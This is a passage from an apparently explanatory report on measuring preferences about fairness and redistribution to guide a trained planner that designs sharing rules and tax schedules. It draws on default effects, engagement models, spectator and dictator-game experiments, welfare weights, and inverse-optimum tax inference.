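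Choices with real stakes also depend on how the options are presented. Beshears and colleagues report on four American companies that changed the default for their retirement savings plans. After six months, 25% to 43% of new employees were in the plan when they had to sign up, compared with 86% to 96% when the company enrolled them automatically and let them leave. Laibson (2010), a member of the same team, gave figures for a typical firm: 40% of workers participated when they had to sign up, 50% when signing up meant ticking a box, 70% when they had to make a decision either way, and 90% when enrolment was automatic.

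This is partly procrastination and partly limited attention. Beshears and colleagues cite a study in which participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional investment funds offered, even though workers could have ignored the extra funds.

Fund games involve similar choices of wording. In the game with unequal endowments, equal sharing gives each player 6.4 coins if everyone contributes. The experimenter could instead show relative payouts, with the richer player getting back 0.64 of the starting endowment and the others 3.2 times theirs. Showing coins draws attention to the equality of the result, while showing relative payouts draws attention to the richer player's loss. Players might well vote differently depending on which figures they saw. If every player in a data set saw the same display, a network trained on their votes cannot separate their views from the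 display's effect.

### Impulse and reflection

People can also hold conflicting preferences at different times. Beshears and colleagues give the example of an investment that lowers satisfaction by 4 units when it is made and raises it by 6 in the next period, for someone who counts everything after the present at half its value. In advance, the person values the investment at 3 − 2 = 1 and plans to make it. When the time comes, the person values it at 3 − 4 = −1 and backs out. At one company, two thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little. A third of those planned to save more within two months, and almost none did.

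Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled what happens when a designer learns only from the impulsive side. They compare the designer to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest wishes the host would take it away. In their model, a person views a stream of items on an online platform. Each item has an average value v while the person is still interested, and takes up time worth W elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability q that the person still wants more. There is also a probability p that the item triggers an impulse to view the next one, whether or not the person wants to. The expected number of items viewed is

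1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

and the expected net benefit to the person is

(v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

A higher p always lengthens the visit, but the person gets nothing from the extra items. The table uses v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | p | q | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| More compulsive | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| More compulsive still | 2/3 | 1/2 | 4 | 0 |
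| More interesting | 0 | 2/3 | 3 | 3 |

A platform that sees a person view three items cannot tell whether the net benefit is 1 or 3. If it keeps raising p by making its content more compulsive, visits get longer until p reaches two thirds. Above that, the person expects to lose from a visit and stops coming. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that, whenever only p varies, the value that maximises viewing leaves the person with no net benefit.

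Compulsive content may also be more enjoyable. If the value of each item in the example rises with p, as 2 + 2p, the net benefit grows from 2 to 3 as p goes from 0 to one half. It then declines, reaching zero when p is about 0.84, while viewing continues to increase. A training objective based on viewing would therefore work well at first and then do harm, and the viewing data would not show the change.

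The platform in this model aims to make people happy, so the harm comes entirely from its assumption that behaviour reveals preference. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that only the reflective side counts in judging a person's welfare, which no record of behaviour could prove. In the model, the decision whether to visit at all is more trustworthy than other choices because the reflective side controls it. By the same logic, players' decisions about whether to join another game under a rule might be better evidence of their considered views than their moves during play.

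### Preferences without words

Some preferences are clear enough to guide choices but hard to describe. Landolt and colleagues chose comparisons because a household can say which of two heating schedules it prefers but can hardly state the cost of a colder room in dollars.

General principles are easier to state, but they often leave out what a planner needs to know. Suppose two people both say that those who contribute more should get more back. One means contributing more coins, and the other means contributing a larger fraction of one's own coins. In the unequal fund game with full contributions, the richer player would receive 16 coins under the first reading and 6.4 under the second. A planner who had only their statement would have to guess which reading each person meant, but a few choices between payouts would show it.

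What people say can also leave out some of what they care about. Bernheim imagines a party guest who says that wine would make her happier than a soft drink, but takes the soft drink because she has to drive home. Her statement about happiness left out the drive, which decided her choice. A survey that asks about satisfaction or fairness relies on each respondent's understanding of the word, which may differ from the researcher's.

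### Is choice the true preference?

Economists have traditionally trusted choices more than words. In the revealed-preference tradition, which goes back to work by Paul Samuelson in 1938, they fit a utility function to people's choices. Such a function exists only if the choices are consistent, so someone who picks an apple over a pear on one occasion must not pick the pear over the apple on another. The function itself only describes behaviour. To evaluate a policy, economists usually also assume that the fitted preferences represent the person's true interests.

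Beshears and colleagues dispute that assumption. They call a person's true interests normative preferences, and argue that choices are a poor guide to them when people passively accept a default, face a complicated problem, have little experience of it, respond to marketing, or weigh the present against the future. A player who votes between two sharing rules after trying both faces no default or advertising. But the player has only brief experience of the rules, and may not have worked out how other people will respond to them.

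The proposed remedies all use behaviour, but give some of it more weight. For example, experienced people's choices should count for more because people learn. New credit-card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, probably because they are still learning rather than because they prefer to pay late. Averaging over many people can cancel out random mistakes, but not mistakes that most of them share, such as believing that their employer's stock is safe. Researchers can also require people to make an active decision, consult well-informed people, or estimate a model that includes both preferences and errors.

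Beshears and colleagues would also give some weight to what people say, and think it strange to infer someone's interests without considering that person's own view. Statements can help show which choices to trust. In one experiment, people who chose cheap index funds were more confident in their decision than people who chose expensive ones. Beshears and colleagues do not think any single method is reliable enough to overrule people. They want governments to offer advice only when several methods agree, and to leave people free to ignore it.

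### Choices that never conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) tried to keep choice as the standard for welfare without assuming that choices are always consistent. They distinguish two readings of the older tradition. In the first, choices matter because they reveal what a person really wants. They adopt the second, which Bernheim traces to the beginnings of revealed preference, in which choice defines welfare and nothing needs to be assumed about what lies behind it.

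Their proposal separates the options from the frame, which is any feature of the situation that may affect the choice but should not matter to a planner, such as the default or the order of a list. One option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the other, in any frame, when both are available. Suppose someone would sell an object for $3 in one frame but insist on $5 in another. A planner can conclude that the object is worth at least $3 and at most $5 to that person. Providing it to them for $2 is an improvement, providing it for $6 is a mistake, and the criterion does not determine whether providing it for $4 is better or worse.

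With the right data, this ranking never contains a cycle, which would be valuable for a program that makes thousands of small changes to a rule. Imagine a voter who picks rule A over B, B over C, and C over A. A planner who has only these comparisons will find a cycle. If the voter also picks A when all three are on offer, that choice conflicts with the choice of C over A, so the criterion leaves A and C unranked and the cycle disappears. Data sets with only pairwise comparisons contain no choices among three or more options.

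However, the criterion often cannot rank the options. In Laibson's typical firm, automatic enrolment raised participation from 40% to 90%, so the default determines whether about half the workers save. For those workers, the criterion cannot rank joining the plan against staying out. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the criterion comes close to ordinary welfare analysis when inconsistencies are small, but a planner most needs guidance when they are large. A training program also needs a score for every rule, which a partial ranking does not supply.

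To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel would discard choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking the wrong way, but do not want to be run over. For the same reason, a researcher might exclude the votes of players who fail a test of how a sharing rule works. Discarding such choices does not help when someone understands the options but prefers one in advance and another in the moment. Asking the person which choice to respect does not help either, because the answer is also a choice made in advance.

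### Who decides what is a mistake

Infante and colleagues object to attempts to recover true preferences by removing errors, which they call preference purification. They argue that this approach assumes every person contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, and that ordinary psychology only gets in the way. They ask the reader to imagine someone with Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and unlimited information, but otherwise ordinary tastes, in a cafeteria where the most prominent dishes sell best. They see no reason to assume that the position of a cream cake would not affect this person's choice. If better reasoning would not remove the influence of framing, such as how prominently a dish is displayed, then that influence is not an error of reasoning.

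Their objection is strongest where no outside standard exists. They accept that someone who pays more than necessary for identical electricity has made a mistake. But for the mug, nothing shows whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low. A method they discuss, designed for physicians who must decide for unconscious patients, estimates how much a patient's survey answers overweight losses and then removes that effect. Applied to the mug, it would give a figure near $3.12. But if giving up a mug hurts more than never having had one, the correction removes something people care about.

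Other economists reply that a planner needs some model of how people choose. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for such models when a policymaker sees inconsistent choices. Rees-Jones (2024), in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis*, describes research that models people's welfare separately from the forces that lead them to act against it. This separation is useful to a mechanism designer, who has to judge results as well as predict behaviour. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by treating rationality as a standard of coherence, which requires no rational agent inside the person. That answers the psychological objection, but preferences can be coherent whichever of the two prices is used to value the mug.

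Bernheim had changed part of his position by 2016. He now doubts that true preferences exist, and would discard a choice only if the person misunderstood how the options led to outcomes. He still gives choices priority over self-reports, because people choosing for themselves and a policymaker choosing on their behalf both aim to select what is best for them. People answering a question about their happiness don't have that aim, and may only want to finish the survey or make a good impression.

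This argument works better for someone choosing lunch than for someone choosing how to divide a fund. A player who votes for a sharing rule is also choosing for the other players, and an impartial spectator is choosing only for other people. The spectator's decision is evidence of a moral view, not of what is best for the spectator, and a person can express a moral view in words as well as in a choice.

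## Surveys and paid experiments on dividing other people's income

Real stakes cannot make impartial spectators more selfish, but they might make them more attentive or less inclined to choose whatever looks generous. If stakes have neither effect, researchers can ask about almost any division of income without paying anyone.

### A stranger's monthly pay

Hufe and Weishaar tested this in late 2022 on 1,602 American adults, a sample that broadly matched the population. On each screen, respondents saw two people described by gender, age, education, parents' education, working hours and earnings, and used a slider to divide the pair's combined earnings between them. Each respondent did this for five to nine pairs.

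Half the respondents also learned that one of the people was real, and that one respondent's choice would determine this person's pay for a month. Hufe and Weishaar had hired a worker on a one-month contract that guaranteed $500. Respondents divided another $5,200 between this worker and the other person in the pair, so the worker could receive between $500 and $5,700. Respondents did not know which person was real, so they had reason to take every case seriously. When Hufe and Weishaar offered $5 for identifying the worker, about 5% of respondents succeeded, which is no better than chance.

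Real stakes made little difference. In the five questions that everyone answered, they changed the average share of earnings going to one person by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The spread of answers was also similar, and respondents took about as long to decide. Hufe and Weishaar made 70 further comparisons within groups such as women, older people and high earners. Two were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the three or four expected by chance.

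Real stakes could still have a modest effect. In the third question, they widened the average gap between the two people's pay by $212, but the reported p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about −$560 to +$980.

The incentive was also weaker than it appeared, because only one answer from one of the roughly 800 people in the group with a real worker would count. For someone who answered five questions, moving $1,000 from one person to the other changed the worker's expected pay by about 25 cents. Respondents who thought about these odds may have treated the task as hypothetical. Hufe and Weishaar preferred a small chance of setting a realistic wage to a larger chance of setting a small payment, and they suggest that other researchers try the alternative.

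The experiment is therefore good evidence that a small chance of determining a stranger's pay does not change spectators' average judgements much. It cannot show how people would divide money that might be their own or vote on a rule they would have to live under.

### The same questions a week later

Answers that do not depend on stakes could still be arbitrary. Hufe and Weishaar invited everyone back after a week, and 44% returned. The second survey had six hypothetical questions, three of them repeats mixed in with new ones. They calculated the correlation between each person's old and new answers to the repeated questions, which is 1 if the two sets rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.56 and the median was 0.91.

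Each person's correlation is unreliable because it is based on only three pairs of answers. The average correlation also reflects differences between the questions. If nearly everyone gives more to people who work longer hours, each person's answers will follow the same pattern in both weeks, even if respondents differ only by chance.

Looking at one question at a time removes this effect, and the correlations drop to between 0.33 and 0.41. At a correlation of 0.37, someone whose answer was one standard deviation above the average would typically be only about a third of a standard deviation above it a week later. Most of the difference between two people's answers to a single question is therefore noise or a change of mind. A survey like this can measure a group's view of a case much better than any one member's.

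Real stakes may have made people slightly more consistent. When Hufe and Weishaar pooled all the repeated answers, the correlation was 0.66 for people who had faced the real worker in the first survey and 0.55 for the others. The gap almost disappeared when they calculated the correlation separately for each person.

The survey also casts doubt on attempts to sort people by a single principle of fairness. Hufe and Weishaar counted people as egalitarian if they split earnings almost equally in every case or all but one, and as libertarian if they left earnings almost unchanged. Among respondents without real stakes, only about 1.5% were egalitarian and 9.5% libertarian. The other 89% varied their answers with the details of the case, such as education and working hours.

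Other methods put far more people in the strict categories. The review *What do people value in equality?* (Grimalda, Brunetti and colleagues, 2025) reports 25.6% egalitarians, 35.2% libertarians and 38.7% who want to equalise opportunities but not results. Part of the discrepancy probably comes from how many chances people get to deviate from a principle. Someone who splits the money equally in one simple case may abandon the principle on learning that one person works 5 hours and the other 50. A planner that modelled a quarter of the population as strict egalitarians could be wrong about most of them once it used more information about people.

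### When generosity costs money

Stakes can matter more when people give away their own money. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, studied a game in which one person divides a sum with a stranger who has no say. In 2021 they asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1. A third knew the payment was real, a third had a one-in-ten chance of being paid, and a third were told the payment was hypothetical.

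The average gift was about 42% of the pound in all three groups. Brañas-Garza and colleagues had expected hypothetical answers to vary more, because people had no reason to take care, but they varied less. Gifts within 10 pence of an equal split were about 10 percentage points more common when the money was hypothetical. Gifts of nearly the whole pound were about 3 points less common, and the share of people who kept everything did not differ significantly.

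In 2025 they repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 new participants. The average gift was £2.05 when the money was hypothetical and £2.12 with a one-in-ten chance of payment, but £1.57 when payment was certain. Compared with the hypothetical group, people who were certain to be paid were about 18 percentage points less likely to split the money equally and 14 percentage points more likely to keep at least £4.50.

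The sum was larger, and the new participants were also 13 years older on average and played the game on its own instead of after two other tasks. However, the hypothetical and one-in-ten groups gave about the same share as in 2021, so the size of the certain payment most likely explains the drop.

When people had a one-in-ten chance of £5, worth 50 pence on average, they acted as if nothing was at stake. This makes Hufe and Weishaar's result less conclusive, since their respondents faced much longer odds, although for a larger sum. But the comparison is indirect, because their respondents were spectators with nothing of their own to lose.

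Brañas-Garza and colleagues also checked whether people understand the word "hypothetical". They gave 299 new participants one of three sets of instructions and asked how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Among people who read that the payment was hypothetical, the average answer was 30%, and fewer than three in ten were certain that no money was involved. The average was 40% among those asked to imagine the situation and 10% among those told outright that the money was not real.

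If many people in an unpaid group expect payment, a comparison with a paid group will understate the effect of stakes. The wording may also affect the answers directly. People gave £2.03 on average after the blunt statement but £1.64 after reading that payment was hypothetical. The second figure is close to the £1.57 that people gave when payment was certain. Participants who felt sure of being paid also gave less than the rest, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant.

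### Weights from transfers between strangers

The slider answers show what people consider a fair split, but a planner with an isoelastic social welfare function needs to know how much more weight to give a dollar that goes to a poorer person. Capozza and Srinivasan estimated these welfare weights from the choices of nearly 4,000 Americans, whom they called Social Architects. Each Architect saw pairs of recipients drawn from seven people with different after-tax incomes, ranging from $8,000 to $500,000. In the main version of the experiment, every pair included the recipient with $70,000.

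In this version, the researchers gave both members of a pair $1,500, and the Architect chose between two transfers. One always took $500 from the richer person and gave $500 to the poorer one. The other at first took and gave $1,000. Architects who preferred the larger transfer then saw less efficient ones, in which the poorer person gained less than the richer one lost, while those who rejected it saw transfers in which the poorer person gained more. Four choices were enough to find roughly where the Architect would be indifferent.

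Suppose an Architect is indifferent between the $500 transfer and one that takes $1,375 to give $625. The second transfer costs the richer person $875 more than the first and gives the poorer person $125 more. These changes must matter equally to the Architect, who therefore values a dollar for the richer person at 125/875, or one seventh, as much as a dollar for the poorer person. At the end of the study, the researchers would carry out one decision by one randomly chosen Architect.

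Across all versions of the experiment, the average inequality aversion (η) was 0.34. At this value, a dollar for someone with twice the income counts for 79 cents. (Capozza and Srinivasan give 66 cents, but that would be correct only if doubling income lowered the weight by exactly 34%.) About 65% of Architects gave more weight to poorer recipients overall, and 35% gave more weight to richer ones. Because the Architects saw incomes after tax, the 65% apparently wanted more redistribution than the tax system provides.

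On a separate survey question, a similar share, 67%, said they wanted the government to redistribute more. But the correlation between an individual's η and their support for redistribution was only 0.37. The two methods therefore give similar estimates of how many people favour redistribution, but a designer using them to identify those people would get different answers.

Republicans had an η about 0.24 lower than other participants, though still above zero on average. Participants with above-median incomes had an η about 0.16 lower than the rest. But differences in welfare weights explained only about 8% of the gap between Republicans and others in support for redistribution. Beliefs about whether inequality harms society explained 27%, and beliefs about whether taxing high earners hurts the economy explained 14%. If a planner inferred welfare weights from opinions about government policy,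 those weights would also reflect many of these beliefs.

Rich and poor spectators may still agree on what makes someone deserving, even if they disagree about how much to redistribute in total. Grimalda and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans from the top and bottom fifths of the income distribution moved money from a real entrepreneur to a real person with a low income. Rich spectators gave 3.9 percentage points less if the recipient worked under six hours a day, and poor spectators gave 3.4 points less.

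### One question, eight versions

Capozza and Srinivasan ran eight versions of their experiment, and the estimates differed more between versions than between political parties. The estimates come from samples adjusted to match the American population.

| Version | η |
|---|---|
| **2021** | |
| $70,000 recipient in every pair, money taken from the richer person | 0.37 |
| $70,000 recipient in every pair, both people described as gaining | 0.51 |
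| $500,000 recipient in every pair, money taken from the richer person | 0.10 |
| $500,000 recipient in every pair, both people described as gaining | 0.14 |
| **2022** | |
| Real recipients, exact incomes | 0.53 |
| Hypothetical recipients, exact incomes | 0.76 |
| Real recipients, income brackets | 0.07 |
| Real recipients, income brackets, participant may be one of them | 0.46 |

Some of these differences come from the arithmetic. An Architect who always chose the most redistributive option would have an η of 2.25 if the $70,000 recipient appeared in every pair, but only 0.57 if the $500,000 recipient did. Architects also redistributed more when the wording made the richer person seem to gain less than when it made the same person seem to lose money, even though the final amounts were identical.

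Unlike Hufe and Weishaar, Capozza and Srinivasan found that stakes affected spectators' choices. Hypothetical choices gave an η of 0.76, compared with 0.53 for real ones. Without the adjustment to match the population, the gap is smaller, with values of 0.67 and 0.58. The low chance that a decision would count cannot explain why only one of the two experiments found an effect, because an Architect's decision was also very unlikely to count.

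The amount of information participants had about the recipients may explain this. Architects knew almost nothing about the recipients except their incomes, so helping the poorer one was the obvious way to look generous. Hufe and Weishaar's respondents saw six characteristics at once, which made it harder to tell which answer would look good. If this explanation is right, hypothetical surveys are safer to rely on for complicated choices than for simple ones between rich and poor.

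How incomes were shown had a larger effect than the stakes. Spectators who saw exact incomes had an η of 0.53, while those who saw brackets had an η of 0.07. Capozza and Srinivasan note that spectators may have imagined different incomes within a bracket such as "$375,000 and above". Their recommended range of 0.3 to 0.6 comes from the median results of only three of the eight versions.

A single η also describes few individuals well. For three quarters of participants, the weights neither rose nor fell consistently with income. The first choice in each pair determined whether an Architect could appear to favour the poorer or the richer person, so one careless answer could reverse the result for that pair.

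Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) registered a follow-up experiment, *Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2*, that addresses some of these problems. They planned to recruit 2,000 people, vary the first choice at random, and repeat the questions after four weeks. Some participants would also have to choose between the final incomes each option would produce, and could continue only if this choice matched their original one. The registry entry, last updated in August 2025, lists no results.

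### Knowing one's own place

Two of the 2022 versions showed recipients' incomes as brackets and differed only in whether participants could receive the money themselves. Participants were spectators in one version, and in the other they took the place of the recipient whose income bracket matched their own. Having a place in the distribution raised η from 0.07 to 0.46.

Self-interest probably explains part of this increase. Most participants had fairly low incomes, and many appeared in only one pair, as its poorer member, so they gained from larger transfers. But Capozza and Srinivasan found a similar shift among people with incomes of $85,000 to $135,000. These participants also appeared in only one pair, but as its richer member, so self-interest would have led them to oppose the larger transfer. Perhaps being part of the distribution also changed how they thought about the other pairs.

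Philosophers have long looked for a position between the spectator and the interested party. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what their own place in it would be. A person behind the veil will have to live with the result, unlike a spectator, but cannot favour their own position because they do not know what it is.

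The fund game shows why choices behind such a veil are hard to interpret. Suppose everyone in the unequal version contributes everything, and a voter is equally likely to become any of the four players. Equal sharing guarantees the voter 6.4 coins. Sharing in proportion to coins paid in gives a one-in-four chance of 16 coins and a three-in-four chance of 3.2, which also averages 6.4. A cautious voter would choose equal sharing even if they cared nothing about the other players. To separate caution from fairness, a researcher could offer the same person the same gamble with no other players involved.

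People can be unsure of their role without being behind a veil of ignorance. In the dictator games run by Brañas-Garza and colleagues, participants chose a split before learning whether they would be the giver or the receiver. But their choice took effect only if they became the giver, so a selfish person would still do best by keeping everything. In an earlier experiment with this arrangement, participants gave an average of 32.4% of €5, slightly more than the 28% to 31% that Brañas-Garza and colleagues cite for dictator games in general.

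### From spectators' answers to a planner's target

Spectators are useful to a mechanism designer mainly because their judgements depend less on their own tax bill or their trust in the government. Surveys can also cover many kinds of people, since the six characteristics in Hufe and Weishaar's survey combine into more than 250,000 different pairs. A designer could ask about a varied sample of these pairs, then fit a model that predicts the average judgement for the rest and estimates how much people reward longer hours or more education.

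Setting a single number for inequality aversion is harder, because the estimate depends so much on the version of the question. In the unequal fund game with proportional sharing, a planner with an η of 0.07 would give up at most about 0.6 of the group's 25.6 coins for equality. That maximum rises to 3.9 coins with an η of 0.53 and to 5.2 with 0.76. Showing incomes as brackets instead of exact figures would therefore change the planner's behaviour more than removing the real stakes would.

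The choice also matters for taxes. Capozza and Srinivasan calculated that the best average marginal income tax rate for the United States would be 41% with an η of 0.3 and 53% with an η of 0.6, compared with an actual average of 28%. A designer could train one planner at each end of the range and see whether the resulting rules differ in ways that matter. Averaging the estimates would make sense only if there were reason to expect their errors to cancel.

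Applying these weights to large changes is also risky. Architects judged one-off transfers of at most $1,500, and Capozza and Srinivasan warn that someone who supports a small transfer may not want to equalise incomes completely. For larger changes, they assume that the weights follow the isoelastic curve, so a planner's score would depend mostly on that assumption.

The recipients in these experiments also could not respond to a decision, so a designer would still need a separate model of how people behave under a rule.

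## Votes, tax schedules and donation records as evidence of preferences

Spectators in an experiment can move money directly from one stranger to another. Voters who want to help the poor usually have to do it through a government, which collects the money by law and spends much of it on other things. Votes and tax laws therefore reflect people's views of real mechanisms as well as their views about who should have what, and the two are hard to separate.

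### Transfers without a government

Rodemeier and Sun compared Americans' transfers to other families with the tax policies Americans vote for. Each participant chose which family should receive a transfer in each of ten pairs. The families' after-tax incomes varied at random between $5,000 and $500,000, and the transfer amounts also varied. *Normative Redistribution Preferences* (2025), the project's entry in a public registry of experiments, lists 2,421 participants in the first wave and 2,456 in the second. Some people in the second wave first read about how taxpayers respond to taxes, or about what earlier participants had chosen. The researchers would carry out only one choice by one participant, using a real family with a similar income, so any single choice was very unlikely to be carried out.

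Suppose the options are $1,000 for a family on $30,000 and $600 for a family on $20,000. Anyone who picks the $600 values a dollar at least 1.67 times as much when it goes to the poorer family. To extend such comparisons to every income, Rodemeier and Sun's *Pre-Analysis Plan for “Taxing Income”* (2025) gives a family with after-tax income C a welfare weight of

e^(−γC)

where γ is higher for people who care more about the poor.

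Over large gaps in income, the exponential curve is much steeper than the isoelastic one. If someone values a dollar 1.5 times as much at $20,000 as at $30,000, the isoelastic curve (with η = 1) implies that they value it 5 times as much at $20,000 as at $100,000, while the exponential curve implies about 26 times as much. Some of the concern for the poor in the results could therefore come from the choice of curve.

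The pilot study also showed wide disagreement. Its estimates imply that a participant at the 10th percentile valued a dollar about 1.6 times as much at $20,000 as at $30,000, and one at the 90th percentile about 29 times as much. A sizeable share of participants always chose the larger transfer or always chose the poorer family. They may have held strong principles or just wanted to finish quickly, so Rodemeier and Sun planned to leave them out when describing the spread of preferences. Their model also cannot represent people who favour the richer family.

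Rodemeier and Sun calculated the best tax schedule for the preferences they had measured, using existing estimates of how much taxable income falls when tax rates rise. They found strong concern for the poor across the political spectrum, and the resulting tax rates were far more progressive than any on existing political agendas. In an earlier summary, *Positive versus Normative Disagreement in Optimal Income Taxation*, they attributed up to 85% of the uncertainty about the best tax rates to disagreement over redistribution, so better evidence about taxpayers' behaviour could leave most of that uncertainty in place.

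Political agendas are an imperfect measure of what voters want, because voters can choose only among the programmes on offer, and each programme also covers subjects such as crime and foreign policy. Someone who wants steeper taxes may vote for a party that opposes them because they prefer its position on another subject. Rodemeier and Sun therefore asked about half of the 1,232 participants in a third wave to state the tax rates they would prefer.

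### A dollar for the Treasury

The other half of the third wave chose between transfers that also sent money to the US Treasury. Many preferred to give a poor family less if the alternative gave more to both the family and the Treasury. Rodemeier and Sun call this "government aversion".

A belief that the government wastes money cannot fully explain such a choice. Someone who thinks the Treasury wastes every dollar should value a dollar for the Treasury at zero and still pick the option that gives the family more. People who refuse that option must either see money for the government as harmful or want the researchers to keep the money for something better.

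The fourth wave explored these explanations with 3,103 people. One group imagined a perfectly efficient government, and another imagined that any money they did not give away would disappear. A third group read that the researchers could spend the savings on other projects, and a control group received no extra information. All the choices were hypothetical because real payments could not go to a perfectly efficient government.

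Rodemeier and Sun concluded that liberals and conservatives have different reasons for their aversion. Liberals favour very progressive taxes, but the misuse of public funds weakens their support. Conservatives object to taxation on principle because they see it as coercive and a violation of property rights. On this account, Americans disagree mostly about institutions and much less about whether to help the poor.

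In August 2026, Rodemeier and Sun registered a fifth wave to measure the aversion more directly. About 500 participants would choose between giving a family $1,000 tax-free and giving it $2,000 minus a tax, which the researchers would donate to the Treasury. The last column of the table shows how much a participant who is indifferent between the two options would value a dollar for the Treasury relative to a dollar for the family.

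| Tax rate | Family receives | Treasury receives | Break-even value of a Treasury dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1,500 | $500 | −$1.00 |
| 45% | $1,100 | $900 | −$0.11 |
| 52% | $960 | $1,040 | $0.04 |
| 65% | $700 | $1,300 | $0.23 |
| 80% | $400 | $1,600 | $0.38 |

Anyone who chooses the tax-free $1,000 over the 45% option accepts $100 less for the family so that the Treasury doesn't get $900. However, that choice also saves the researchers $1,000, so they would still have to rule out that people were trying to save them money.

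About 500 more participants would choose among three complete schedules of after-tax income. One approximates the current American system, one follows from the transfer choices, and one adjusts those choices for government aversion. Rodemeier and Sun planned to send the combined results to two congressional committees and to tell participants so in advance. The answers could then influence policy, which Poe and Vossler regard as the condition for honest survey answers.

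### Objections to the mechanism itself

A designer who wants a planner to follow people's values could train it on the transfer choices and ignore the votes. This makes sense if voters object only to waste, as Mara did, because a rule that pays out every coin would meet their objection.

An objection to coercion is different because it is a preference about mechanisms. Someone may want the poor to have more money but think it wrong to take it from others by force. The objection still applies to a tax schedule designed by a neural network, which is as compulsory as one designed by a legislature. If the designer removes the objection from the data, the planner will pursue outcomes this person wants by means they reject. The objection has less force against a sharing rule in a game that people freely joined.

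Voters also seem to care how a policy reduces inequality. In *Americans favor predistributive over redistributive economic policies*, Broska, Kamphorst and Willer report that Americans prefer policies that change incomes before tax ("predistribution"), such as a higher minimum wage, to taxes and transfers. But Kuziemko, Longuet-Marx and Naidu, in *Compensate the Losers?*, found that educated Americans are more opposed than others to predistribution, while education makes almost no difference to support for taxes and transfers. These views may again depend partly on beliefs, such as whether a higher minimum wage reduces employment.

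But a designer need not respect every objection to a mechanism. *Value in equality* (2025), a policy brief from the International Panel on Social Progress, lists racial antagonism as one reason people oppose redistribution, since rich ethnic majorities may restrict it to avoid helping poor minorities. A planner trained to satisfy all the preferences in the votes would satisfy this one too. The designer has to decide which objections count, but votes alone do not show why people opposed a tax.

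Everyday choices can conflict with votes in a similar way. Portland State University's *Why Do Voters and Homebuyers Disagree With Themselves?* (2026) describes research by Corey Lang and Jarron VanCeylon on public goods such as parks and schools. Democrats and Republicans consistently differ on ballot measures to fund them, but show similar preferences for living near them. A home purchase shows that a family values having a park nearby, but not that the family thinks everyone should have to pay for one.

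### Reading preferences off a tax schedule

Rodemeier and Sun calculated a tax schedule from people's welfare weights. Economists can also do the reverse, using the inverse-optimum method. They assume that the existing schedule is the best one according to the values of whoever set it, and work out what those values must be.

For the top tax bracket, the standard formula is

τ = (1 − g) / (1 − g + a × e)

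where τ is the tax rate on each extra dollar and g is the welfare weight on top earners, with a dollar of public revenue counting as 1. The elasticity e is the percentage by which taxable income falls when the share people keep of each extra dollar falls by 1%. The number a describes how far incomes in the bracket extend above its threshold. It equals their average income divided by the part of that average above the threshold.

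Suppose the top bracket starts at $400,000, the average income in it is $1.2 million, and the rate is 50%. The average exceeds the threshold by $800,000, so a is 1.5. Raising the rate to 51% would cost the average top earner $8,000 before any change in behaviour. It would also reduce what they keep of an extra dollar from 50 cents to 49, a fall of 2%.

If e is 0.25, their taxable income falls by 0.5%, or $6,000, and the government loses $3,000 in tax on that income. It therefore gains only $5,000 from a change that costs the top earner $8,000. The income they forgo adds almost nothing to this cost, because the last dollar they earned was barely worth the effort. If 50% is the best rate, the planner must be indifferent to this small change, and so must value a dollar for a top earner at 5,000/8,000, or 0.625, of a dollar of public revenue.

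If e is 0.5 instead, taxable income falls by $12,000 and the government loses $6,000 in tax, for a net gain of only $2,000. The implied weight drops to 2,000/8,000, or 0.25. Rearranging the formula gives the general result:

g = 1 − a × e × τ / (1 − τ)

The weight is zero at an elasticity of two thirds and negative above that, as if the planner were willing to give up revenue to make top earners poorer.

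The tax rate is the same in all these cases, so the inferred preference varies only with the assumed response. An error in e would also affect the tax rates that Rodemeier and Sun recommend, but not the welfare weights they measure, because their participants' choices involve no taxpayers who might work less.

The assumed response is uncertain. Neisser compared 1,720 estimates of such elasticities from 61 studies and found that they vary with the setting and the researcher's method, and that researchers report their results selectively. The kind of response matters as well as its size. Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for higher earners* summarises work by Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, who allowed for three responses to higher taxes, including shifting income between categories and bargaining over pay. They calculated an optimal top rate of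 83%, much higher than with a single elasticity. A legislature that sets the rate at 50% would appear more protective of the rich under their model than under the simpler one.

Economists can replace the single elasticity with a fuller model of behaviour. *Measuring Redistributive Preferences Implicit in Tax Policy* (Isaak and Jessen, 2026) inferred the weights in the German tax and benefit system from a simulation of households' decisions about work. In the simulation, couples decide jointly and people can start or stop working. This removes some crude assumptions, but the inferred weights still depend on predictions of what people would do under taxes they do not face.

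The method also works for proposals that never become law. Bierbrauer, Blömer and colleagues (2024), in *A reform-oriented approach to political parties' revealed social preferences*, applied it to parties' election promises. They calculated the benefit of each proposed reform to the people affected, per dollar of cost to the government, and took the inverse as the welfare weight. In the example with an elasticity of 0.25, cutting the top rate by a point would give each top earner about $8,000 and cost the government about $5,000 per earner. The benefit is $1.60 per dollar, so the weight is again 0.625. These weights are inferred from promises, which may reflect a party's electoral strategy as much as its values.

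### Chosen weights and implied weights

Capozza and Srinivasan compared the weights implied by their Social Architects' choices with those that other economists had inferred from American policy. The Architects' weights were 3 to 6 times as progressive as those implied by the income tax schedule, but 1.1 to 2.2 times as progressive as those implied by transfer programmes.

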